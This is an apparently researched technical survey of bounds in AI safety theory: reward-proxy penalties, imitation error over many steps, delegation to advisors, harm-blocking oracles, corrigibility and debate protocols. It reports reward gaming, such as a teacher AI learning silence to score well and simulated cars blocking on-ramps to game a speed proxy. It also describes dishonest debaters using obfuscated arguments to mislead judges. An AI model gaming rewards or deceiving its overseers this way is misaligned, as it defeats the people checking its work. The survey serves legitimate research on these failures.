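The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model. They trained an AI to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

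With a budget of 20 nats, or 0.08 per token, the AI learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The AI used most of its budget early in the conversation. After that, staying silent used little more, because the base model assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher 89% of the time. The experiment did not test whether a simple strategy can generally achieve near-maximal reward, which the theorem also requires.

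The paper proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any limit on KL divergence from the imitator then also holds for KL divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

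### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence is useful because ε√C(π) already bounds the error, so a penalty on C(π) acts directly on the bound. Huang and colleagues turn this into a sampling method. It multiplies each answer's original probability by

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With the right β, the regret is at most a constant times ε√C, where C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. This matches the lower bound, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee.

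For the three answers, the method gives the harmful one about 0.03% of the time. If that answer's score were 10, and β were adjusted for the larger error, the rate would rise to only 0.3%. However, the right β depends on ε and C, which the developer may not know.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, extend the idea to AIs that take many actions. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation r across the situations and actions that the original policy produces. If G is the gain in learned reward and χ² is the divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produce, then

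gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations under the original policy. The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the learned reward that the true reward does not explain, which has variance 1 − r².

In the three-answer example, r is 0.99997. For the policy that always gives the good answer, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.447, and the actual gain is 0.45. For the policy that always gives the harmful answer, the theorem allows a loss of 0.55, which is the actual loss and the largest possible.

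Real proxies are much less accurate, and the guarantee weakens quickly. Keeping the original policy gives a gain of zero, so the bound guarantees an improvement only when G exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). G can't exceed √χ², and to guarantee any improvement it must exceed about 44% of that maximum when r = 0.9 and 87% when r = 0.5. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound isn't positive for any policy. If a policy does anything that the original never does, χ² is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee for new strategies.

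They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the true reward is based on total commuting time and the learned reward on average speed. Without a penalty, the AI's cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
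|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every environment, optimising without a penalty was worse than not optimising. The chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty in all of them, though for the chatbot the difference was small. Insulin dosing shows why it matters to compare situations as well as actions, because giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

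These results are for the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. A developer with only the learned reward would have to estimate r instead, and an overestimate makes the penalty too weak.

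## How does error grow with the number of steps an AI takes?

Most of the bounds so far concern a single answer. An AI that takes many steps helps create the situations it faces later, as the insulin-dosing AI did. Its mistakes may lead to situations unlike any in its training data. How fast the error grows with the number of steps T depends mainly on whether the AI, or someone helping it, can recover from a mistake.

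### Imitation and the factor of T²

The simplest way to teach an AI a task is behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to predict an expert's action in each state from recorded demonstrations. Suppose the learned policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, prove a bound on the extra cost that is quadratic in the length of the task:

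extra cost over T steps ≤ εT².

If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the proof only needs to consider the learner's first mistake. Until then, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states, where its error rate, ε, is known. By the union bound, the probability that it makes a mistake within T steps is at most εT. After that, it may be in a state that no demonstration covers and do everything wrong, which adds at most T to its total loss. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the expected added loss is at most εT².

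The total cost can't exceed T, so the bound is vacuous once T reaches 1/ε. The table shows a task in which the expert's cost is zero, the learner errs at each step with probability 0.001, and a single mistake causes a cost of 1 at that step and every later one.

| Steps | Actual extra cost | Bound, εT² | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 (vacuous) | 1,000 |
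| 10,000 | 9,001 | 100,000 (vacuous) | 10,000 |

For short tasks, the bound is about twice the true total error, because a later mistake has fewer remaining steps to affect. The bound would be exact if the same average error rate came entirely from mistakes at the first step, so removing the T² requires further assumptions.

Mistakes can accumulate even when they are reversible. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a program that learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item but, in use, must rely on its own previous output. If the program's error rate in training is 0.001, their formula gives about 284 wrong items in a sequence of 1,000.

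### Correction on the learner's own states

The same paper introduces DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects training data from the states the learner visits. DAgger trains the first policy on ordinary demonstrations. The learner then acts, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process.

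The error rate ε now refers to the learner's own states, which allows a different proof. Imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Raising t from 0 to T turns a run by the expert into a run by the learner, one step at a time. Each change matters only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert acts from then on. Adding up the T changes gives

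extra cost over T steps ≤ uεT.

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 5 over 1,000 steps and 50 over 10,000, which is 0.5% of the maximum in both cases. The bound becomes vacuous only when uε reaches 1, however long the task is. But in the task from the table, even the expert can't undo a mistake, so u equals T and the bound is εT² again.

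DAgger needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches. In the tests by Ross and colleagues, that was a person for a kart-racing game and a near-optimal planning program for Super Mario Bros., and DAgger outperformed the earlier methods in both. The guarantee calls for a number of rounds roughly proportional to T if each round supplies unlimited data, and to u²T² if each supplies only a few runs. Its ε is also a less comfortable quantity than before. It is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve on all the states collected, including the odd ones that early, clumsy policies stumbled into. (Both growth rates take ε as given. Reducing it at each step, for instance by a vote among several copies, is a separate remedy.)

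### Counting runs instead of steps

For over a decade, the gap between T² and T was the main theoretical argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the gap came from the analysis. They study cloning with the log loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's actions, added up over the run. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. If the expert is deterministic and is one of h candidate policies, then after m demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

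extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2h/δ)/m,

where R is the highest possible total cost of a run. When every step can cost 1, R is T and the bound is linear in T. When the only cost is 1 for failing the task as a whole, R is 1 and the number of steps drops out.

The reason is easiest to see when all the candidates are deterministic. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a run with probability q matches all m demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^m, which is at most e^(−qm). By the union bound over the h candidates, the probability that some candidate this bad or worse matches them all is at most h·e^(−qm), which equals δ when q = ln(h/δ)/m. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits the demonstrations will complete a new run without mistakes at least 1 − ln(h/δ)/m of the time. The number of steps, T, doesn't appear in this bound because each demonstration tests a policy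 on all its steps. The classical analysis treats the same ln(h/δ)/m as a bound on the error per step, then multiplies it by T².

With 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.01, the bound of Foster and colleagues stops being vacuous at 98 demonstrations and falls to 1% of the maximum cost at about 9,800. These thresholds are the same whether a run has ten steps or a million. For a policy that takes a million bits to describe, they rise to 5.5 million and 555 million demonstrations.

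Linear growth is unavoidable when every step can add to the error. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of order T/m that holds even for learners that can question the expert while they act. To see why, suppose one run in m stays entirely in an unusual state with two possible actions. There is about a 37% chance that none of the m demonstrations includes that state. The learner then has to guess, and half the time it guesses wrong and adds 1 to the error at every step. This contributes about 0.18 × T/m to the expected total error. Asking questions hardly helps, because the learner almost never sees that state during training.

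The bound avoids T² growth only under conditions that can fail. The learner must use the same policy at every step. If it fits a separate policy to each step, ln h grows in proportion to T and the bound is quadratic again. The expert must also be deterministic. If the expert acts differently in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed for a given extra cost can again grow with T².

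The third condition, that some candidate matches the expert exactly, seems the least realistic. A self-driving car that lacks one of the driver's cues will make some errors however much driving it observes, so the error rate ε has a floor above zero. In the task from the table, the extra cost is then back to order εT². *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, a 2025 paper, studies this case, where the learner cannot represent the expert.

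### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The constant u in the DAgger bound is small only if somebody can recover from a mistake. Regret bounds for reinforcement learning, where an AI learns from rewards by trial and error, usually rely on a similar condition. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example where recovery is impossible. One of two actions earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while the other leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. The agent doesn't know which action is which. If it first tries action a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p when a is safe and with probability p when a is bad. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in at least one of the two worlds the agent loses, on average, about half of all possible reward or more. Every algorithm therefore has regret that grows in proportion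 to T in at least one of these worlds.

Standard theorems avoid the problem either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. With episodes, either the world restarts after each one or the agent is compared only with what was still achievable when the episode began. Under that comparison, an agent already in a trap has no regret, since no agent could do better from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this type for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

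Kosoy instead lets the agent delegate individual decisions to an advisor. The agent starts with h equally likely hypotheses about the world and the advisor. Every so often, it picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates the decision and learns from what the advisor does. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

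Let T be the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which it discounts reward at each step. The average regret per step is then of order T^(−1/4) and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). Over 100 million steps, these rates alone would give an average regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations. With the other factors included, the regret bound is

C × [h⁶ × ln h × (1/p + A) × (τ + 1)/T]^(1/4),

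where C is an unspecified constant, A is the number of actions, p is the lowest probability with which the advisor takes a best action, and τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. For 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, p = 0.1, τ = 1 and C = 1, the bound is vacuous until T reaches about 64 million. This is a worst case over the hypotheses. For the average over them, h⁶ becomes h², and 6,400 steps are enough.

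The advisor must never enter a trap and must sometimes take a best action, but it doesn't otherwise have to be very good. One of the h hypotheses must also be exactly right about both the world and the advisor. This is a strong requirement because the bound is useful only when h is small.

### Imitation without restarts

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) extends the analysis from a finite list of models to an infinite one. Its imitator can consider infinitely many models of the demonstrator, such as every program of a certain kind, as long as its prior gives the true model some weight w above zero. The imitator has to learn without restarts. It asks the demonstrator more often when its plausible models disagree more, as does the cautious imitator that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later proposed.

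A model counts as plausible if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the likelier models. The true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so setting α = δw limits the chance of failure to δ, no matter how many steps follow. The paper also proves that the cubes of the imitator's query probabilities add up, on average, to at most

s = A × (24/w + 12)/α³,

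even over an infinite run. By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of queries in T steps is then at most (sT²)^(1/3). The KL divergence between what happens under the imitator and what would have happened under the demonstrator also grows no faster than T^(2/3), as long as the true model stays plausible. Per step, both go to zero.

With α = δw, s grows as 1/w⁴, and the query bound is vacuous until T exceeds s, because the imitator can't ask for help more than once per step. In the paper's simulation, a demonstrator at a travel agency describes restaurants for three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator has 531,441 equally likely models of the demonstrator and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴, which makes s about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the bound is vacuous at 32,768 steps. Yet over that many steps the imitator asked for help only about 487 times on average, and no client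 quit in 20 runs.

A further theorem shows that a dangerous event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, apart from the small chance that the true model drops out. But the bound on the imitator's probability of causing the event falls only like a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. Even with two candidate models, two actions, δ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the bound is vacuous unless the demonstrator would cause the event with probability below about 10⁻⁹²³.

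For short runs, a cruder argument gives a much better bound. While the true model is plausible, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, and its queries can raise the action's total probability to at most twice the demonstrator's. Over T steps, therefore, no event can become more than 2^T times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. For 100 steps, this bound is informative for any event that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below 8 × 10⁻³¹. The guarantee is strongest for events that the demonstrator would never cause, which remain impossible for as long as the true model stays plausible.

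A developer has to guess w to choose α. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an initial period of pure demonstration could raise the weight on the truth, if most of the wrong models soon make different predictions from the true one. They leave open what happens when the prior contains only an approximation of the demonstrator, which is the realistic case.

### A limit on the risk of each action

The same idea can be used to screen the actions of an AI that doesn't imitate anyone. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a separate system that holds many theories of the world and blocks an action if the action's risk of harm may be too high. The true risk is the one given by the true theory, but nobody can identify that theory.

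Let w again be the prior weight on the truth. As data come in, the reciprocal of the truth's current weight never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its initial value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the weight on the truth never falls below δw. Multiply that weight by the true risk, and the product can't exceed the largest such product over all theories. Therefore

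true risk ≤ (largest value of weight × risk over all theories)/(δw).

This bound holds at every step at once, so the chance that the guarantee fails doesn't grow with T. But the bound is often vacuous. If w = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the denominator is 10⁻⁵. The bound then reaches 1 if harm is certain under a theory with a weight of one in 100,000, or if the probability of harm is one in 100,000 under a theory with nearly all the weight.

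The paper's stronger bound is the highest risk assigned by any plausible theory, where "plausible" is defined as in the imitation paper, with α below δw. This bound can't exceed 1, and it no longer inflates a small risk on which the plausible theories agree. It is still trivial whenever one plausible theory assigns harm a probability of 1, and with α just under 10⁻⁵, a theory needs very little weight to be plausible. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule that uses the theory with the largest product of weight and risk is eventually safe, but the theorem does not say how many observations this takes.

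Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories, in which a reward above a threshold makes the machine explode. The stronger bound is guaranteed to hold at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of the time, a fraction that becomes negative once α exceeds about 0.001. The safeguard blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the risk over all theories.

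Risk also accumulates over steps when the limit applies to each action separately. In this game, a limit of 10% per action allows a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps.

### Staying correctable over many rounds

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models this as a game. In each round, the AI can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's approval. Its reward is a weighted sum of five goals: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of the other goals.

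In a single round, the bound on the probability of a violation grows linearly with ε, where the AI's reward is within ε of the best possible. ε combines planning error with four times the error in the learned reward. If a kind of violation lowers the AI's reward by at least some margin, the AI commits it with probability at most ε divided by that margin. The union bound adds these probabilities for the three kinds of violation that matter: acting or switching off without approval, lying, and causing irreversible effects.

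Over T rounds the bound grows exponentially. The AI discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, so a violation in a late round costs it very little, and a nearly optimal policy can include that violation with a high probability. The bound is

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where C depends on the margins. A γ close to 1 would slow this growth, but the theorem doesn't allow one, because each margin also has to outweigh anything the AI could gain in later rounds by a violation now. According to Nayebi, suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 at best. The true limit is lower. Raising a weight to widen one margin also raises the rewards at stake later, and satisfying all the conditions together requires γ below 1/11. Such an AI gives a reward two rounds ahead less than 1% of its full value.

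If γ = 0.05, ε = 10⁻⁶, and the weights are close to 2, 1, 1 and 1 on the first four goals and negligible on the task, the failure bound is 5% after four rounds and vacuous after five. For larger γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards to limit how much later rounds can contribute.

Two other parts of the theorem are even weaker. One concerns a "control meter" that rises from 0 to 1 as people gradually lose control. The probability that the meter passes a level λ is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). Since λ is at most 1, this bound is never below 95% for ten rounds or 99.5% for a hundred. In the other part, the AI is guaranteed to do more good than harm if the worst safe round is at least as useful as the best possible round. This condition can hold only if every safe round is already as useful as possible, and the ε allowed by the formula is then exactly zero.

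### Longer goals and better world models

More steps can also make a guarantee tighter. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as L sub-goals in sequence. They assume that for every such goal the agent succeeds at least 1 − f times as often as the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

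√( 2P(1 − P)/((L − 1)(1 − f)) ).

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as making the transition occur at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. The agent's first decision shows which goal it favours. Repeating this with other thresholds shows where the agent switches goals, which gives an estimate of P, the transition's probability. Longer goals, which involve more attempts, distinguish similar probabilities more sharply, just as a longer series of coin flips does.

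| Sub-goals L | Error bound for P = 0.5, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 (vacuous) |
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

Always guessing 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so the first row gives no information. For agents that pursue only immediate results, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can improve on a trivial bound, because such an agent can be optimal without any information about the probabilities. But an agent that can handle 1,001 sub-goals reveals P to within 0.07, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent.

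This is consistent with the earlier results. The imitation bounds assume a small error per step and limit how badly the whole task can go. This theorem assumes success at the whole task, which is much harder to achieve as L grows, and derives a result about the single steps.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and can reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the result to partially observed environments. In the original paper's experiments, which used 20 states and 5 actions, the agents violated the theorem's main assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted models still fell in proportion to 1/√L.

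The error bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a million, the bound at 1,001 sub-goals with f = 0.1 is 0.000047, which is 47 times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence even if its policy contains no information about a one-in-a-million disaster.

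## How does the cost of a reliable debate grow with its depth?

Imitation and delegation both rely on a person who can show or check the right action, but for many tasks nobody can. A reviewer has no time to read ten million lines of code, and may not understand a research plan well enough to spot a mistake in it. In a debate, a second AI attacks the first one's answer, and a person judges only the small point they end up disagreeing on. How much a win proves depends on the debate's depth d, the number of times the debaters break a claim into sub-claims before the person judges one.

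### The game and its first theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both sides always make their best move, the end of that path shows who would have won if the whole tree had been examined.

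"AI safety via debate" proves that, with perfect play, debate gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE when the judge is any reasonably fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob names that half. They repeat this on the half he names until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. There are about 10³⁰ numbers, but the debate lasts 100 rounds and the judge tests only one number.

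*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of s logic gates can answer a yes/no question, reading log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate is enough for the judge. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, gives the address of a gate whose output is wrong, and the judge checks that output against the gate's two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. The judge's time is therefore not the main obstacle, at least when the debaters have unlimited computing power.

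Many questions also depend on human judgment, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. Theorists model that judgment as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query without seeing inside. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the most famous theorems about checking a single powerful prover's work become false when the computation includes an oracle. Making two provers compete restores much of what those theorems offered.

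### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said only experiments could show whether it holds in a given setting. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that it often fails. They ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater can usually build an obfuscated argument. Both sides know such an argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

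Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 2,048 bits long. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She divides the candidates into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of the claims is false, but choosing correctly every time would mean factoring the number. The smaller factor has at most 1,024 bits, so reaching it takes about a thousand halvings. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of reaching that factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

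Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could see that factoring is harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

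The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, so the judge can hardly tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose a flaw if the argument were wrong. That is possible when the argument is small, or when it is so robust that it can be wrong only by containing many flaws. The theorems of 2026 quantify this conclusion.

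### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. Alice writes out every step of an argument that a person could in principle check in full. Bob reads all of it and points to a wrong step, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to produce the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited power. If human answers are consistent, the number of judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

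A reliable debate requires the full argument to exist. If Alice supports a claim with 99 sub-claims, supports each of those with 99 more, and continues for ten levels, the lowest level contains about 9 × 10¹⁹ claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a conclusion with a short justification in terms an AI understands can still need far too many steps in terms a person can judge.

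Debates need more human answers when judges are inconsistent. In one example from the 2023 paper, an AI reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one because of a flaw. It must state the probability that a human rater would agree, say 75%, and if Bob objects, human raters settle whether that figure is right. This takes on the order of K² human answers, where K bounds how sensitive the final result is to those answers. If no single answer's probability changes by more than x, the result's probability changes by less than Kx. Even with K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers with the constants printed in the protocol. K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the protocol saves no human effort.

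### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to recursive debate, with Alice as the prover and Bob as an estimator. Bob only has to give sensible probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the question into q sub-claims whose answers together settle it.
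3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out which answer to the question it implies. Alice gains if Bob's earlier figure was off in the direction she predicted, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, Bob's probability for it becomes the new figure in dispute, and the debate returns to step 2. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the draw.

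Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among 100, and neither side can tell which it is. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only 0.01, so she gains almost nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have lost 99 times out of 100.

Bob could abuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, even if the errors always occur together. For example, a conclusion might depend on the majority verdict of 99 papers, 66 of which support it. If each paper's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority almost never changes. But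 if errors always occur in 17 supporting papers at once, the majority can change 39% of the time. So ρ is about 3.9 here, rounded to 4 in the literature.

The theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, or how likely one sub-claim is given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses the plain probability of error in each sub-claim, as above. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three authors, found and fixed the mistake.

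Completeness, one half of the corrected theorem, means that an honest Alice does well. If she has a stable argument and can answer all of its sub-claims, her expected reward is at least ρ^(−(d+1)) against any Bob. Suppose ρ is 4 and Bob's first estimate is off by 0.8. To make his later estimates look consistent with it, he must be off by at least 0.2 on some sub-claim, because the argument is stable, and Alice picks that sub-claim. His error may shrink fourfold in each round, but the protocol also multiplies the rewards by four each round. Bob therefore gains nothing by delaying the correction, and in the last round he faces a human judgment.

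Soundness means that a dishonest Alice does badly. For any Alice there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

(fraction of questions she answers correctly) × ρ^(−(d+1)) + η,

where η is as small as one likes. The size of this Bob, measured in computing steps that may each consult Alice, is of order q × 2^(3q) × ℓ × d²/η², with ℓ the length of the question in bits. The proof starts with uninformative probabilities and adjusts them as long as Alice could tell them apart from the truth, which can't go on for long. However, each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody can actually run this procedure. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, and training still has to find him. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it doesn't rule out a confident lie on one particular question.

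### How exact the training has to be

Training never ends exactly at the best strategies. Let α be the most that either side could still gain by changing strategy, with Bob responding to whatever Alice has chosen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if

α < ε/ρ^(d+1),

and if questions without a stable argument, and questions with sub-claims that Alice can't answer, each make up no more than that same tiny fraction.

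For a debate of depth 10 with ρ = 4 at every level, ρ^(d+1) is about 4.2 million. Guaranteeing 95% correct answers (ε = 0.01) then requires α below 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1. The bound is vacuous at ε = 0.2, so the theorem gives no guarantee if α exceeds about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Such precision is necessary because, when both sides play well, Alice earns only about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ more by always being right than by always being wrong.

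The estimator's size grows even faster, because η must shrink with α. The factor 1/η² is ρ^(2d+2)/ε², or about 2 × 10¹⁷ in this example. The factor 2^(3q) is only 512 if Alice uses three sub-claims per level, but it is about 10⁸⁹ with 99 papers. The theorem is meant for small, fixed values of q.

### Catching a lie by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Bob first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities set by a formula, and the debate moves to it. After d levels, the judge checks the last answer.

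The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the definition of stability. Each sub-claim gets a non-negative weight, such that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example with 66 supporting papers out of 99, overturning the majority means reversing at least 17 of the 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each supporting paper is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, reversing any one of them overturns the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. For a chain of reasoning in which all q steps must be right, ρ is q.

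Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice is lying about the main claim, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn her conclusion, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1, out of at most ρ. Bob therefore lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at the next level, where Alice is now defending a false sub-claim. Over d levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least

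ρ^(−d),

and repeating the debate ρ^d × ln(1/δ) times catches it with probability at least 1 − δ. If the permitted chance of a miss shrinks in proportion to the length of the question, the number of debates is about ρ^d times the logarithm of that length.

The table shows ρ^d for both versions of the 99-paper example, if every level of the argument has the same form.

| Depth | 66 of 99 papers (ρ = 4) | 50 of 99 papers (ρ = 50) | Checking every part |
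|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 3 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 310 million | 9.5 billion |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 9.5 × 10³³ | 8.2 × 10³⁹ |

At depth 10, about a million debates give a 63% chance of catching a lie about a well-supported claim, and 4.8 million give a 99% chance. A 99% chance of catching a lie about the narrowly supported claim takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ debates. A single debate about that claim is practically worthless as evidence, since its chance of catching a lie is only 10⁻¹⁷.

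The number of debates needed grows exponentially with depth, but so does the size of the argument they cover. With ρ = 4, a million debates replace inspecting 9 × 10¹⁹ parts, and the number of debates grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the argument's size. With ρ = 50, it grows as the 0.85 power, which is little better than reading the whole argument. Depth increases slowly as debates are added, since running a thousand times as many adds five levels at ρ = 4 and fewer than two at ρ = 50.

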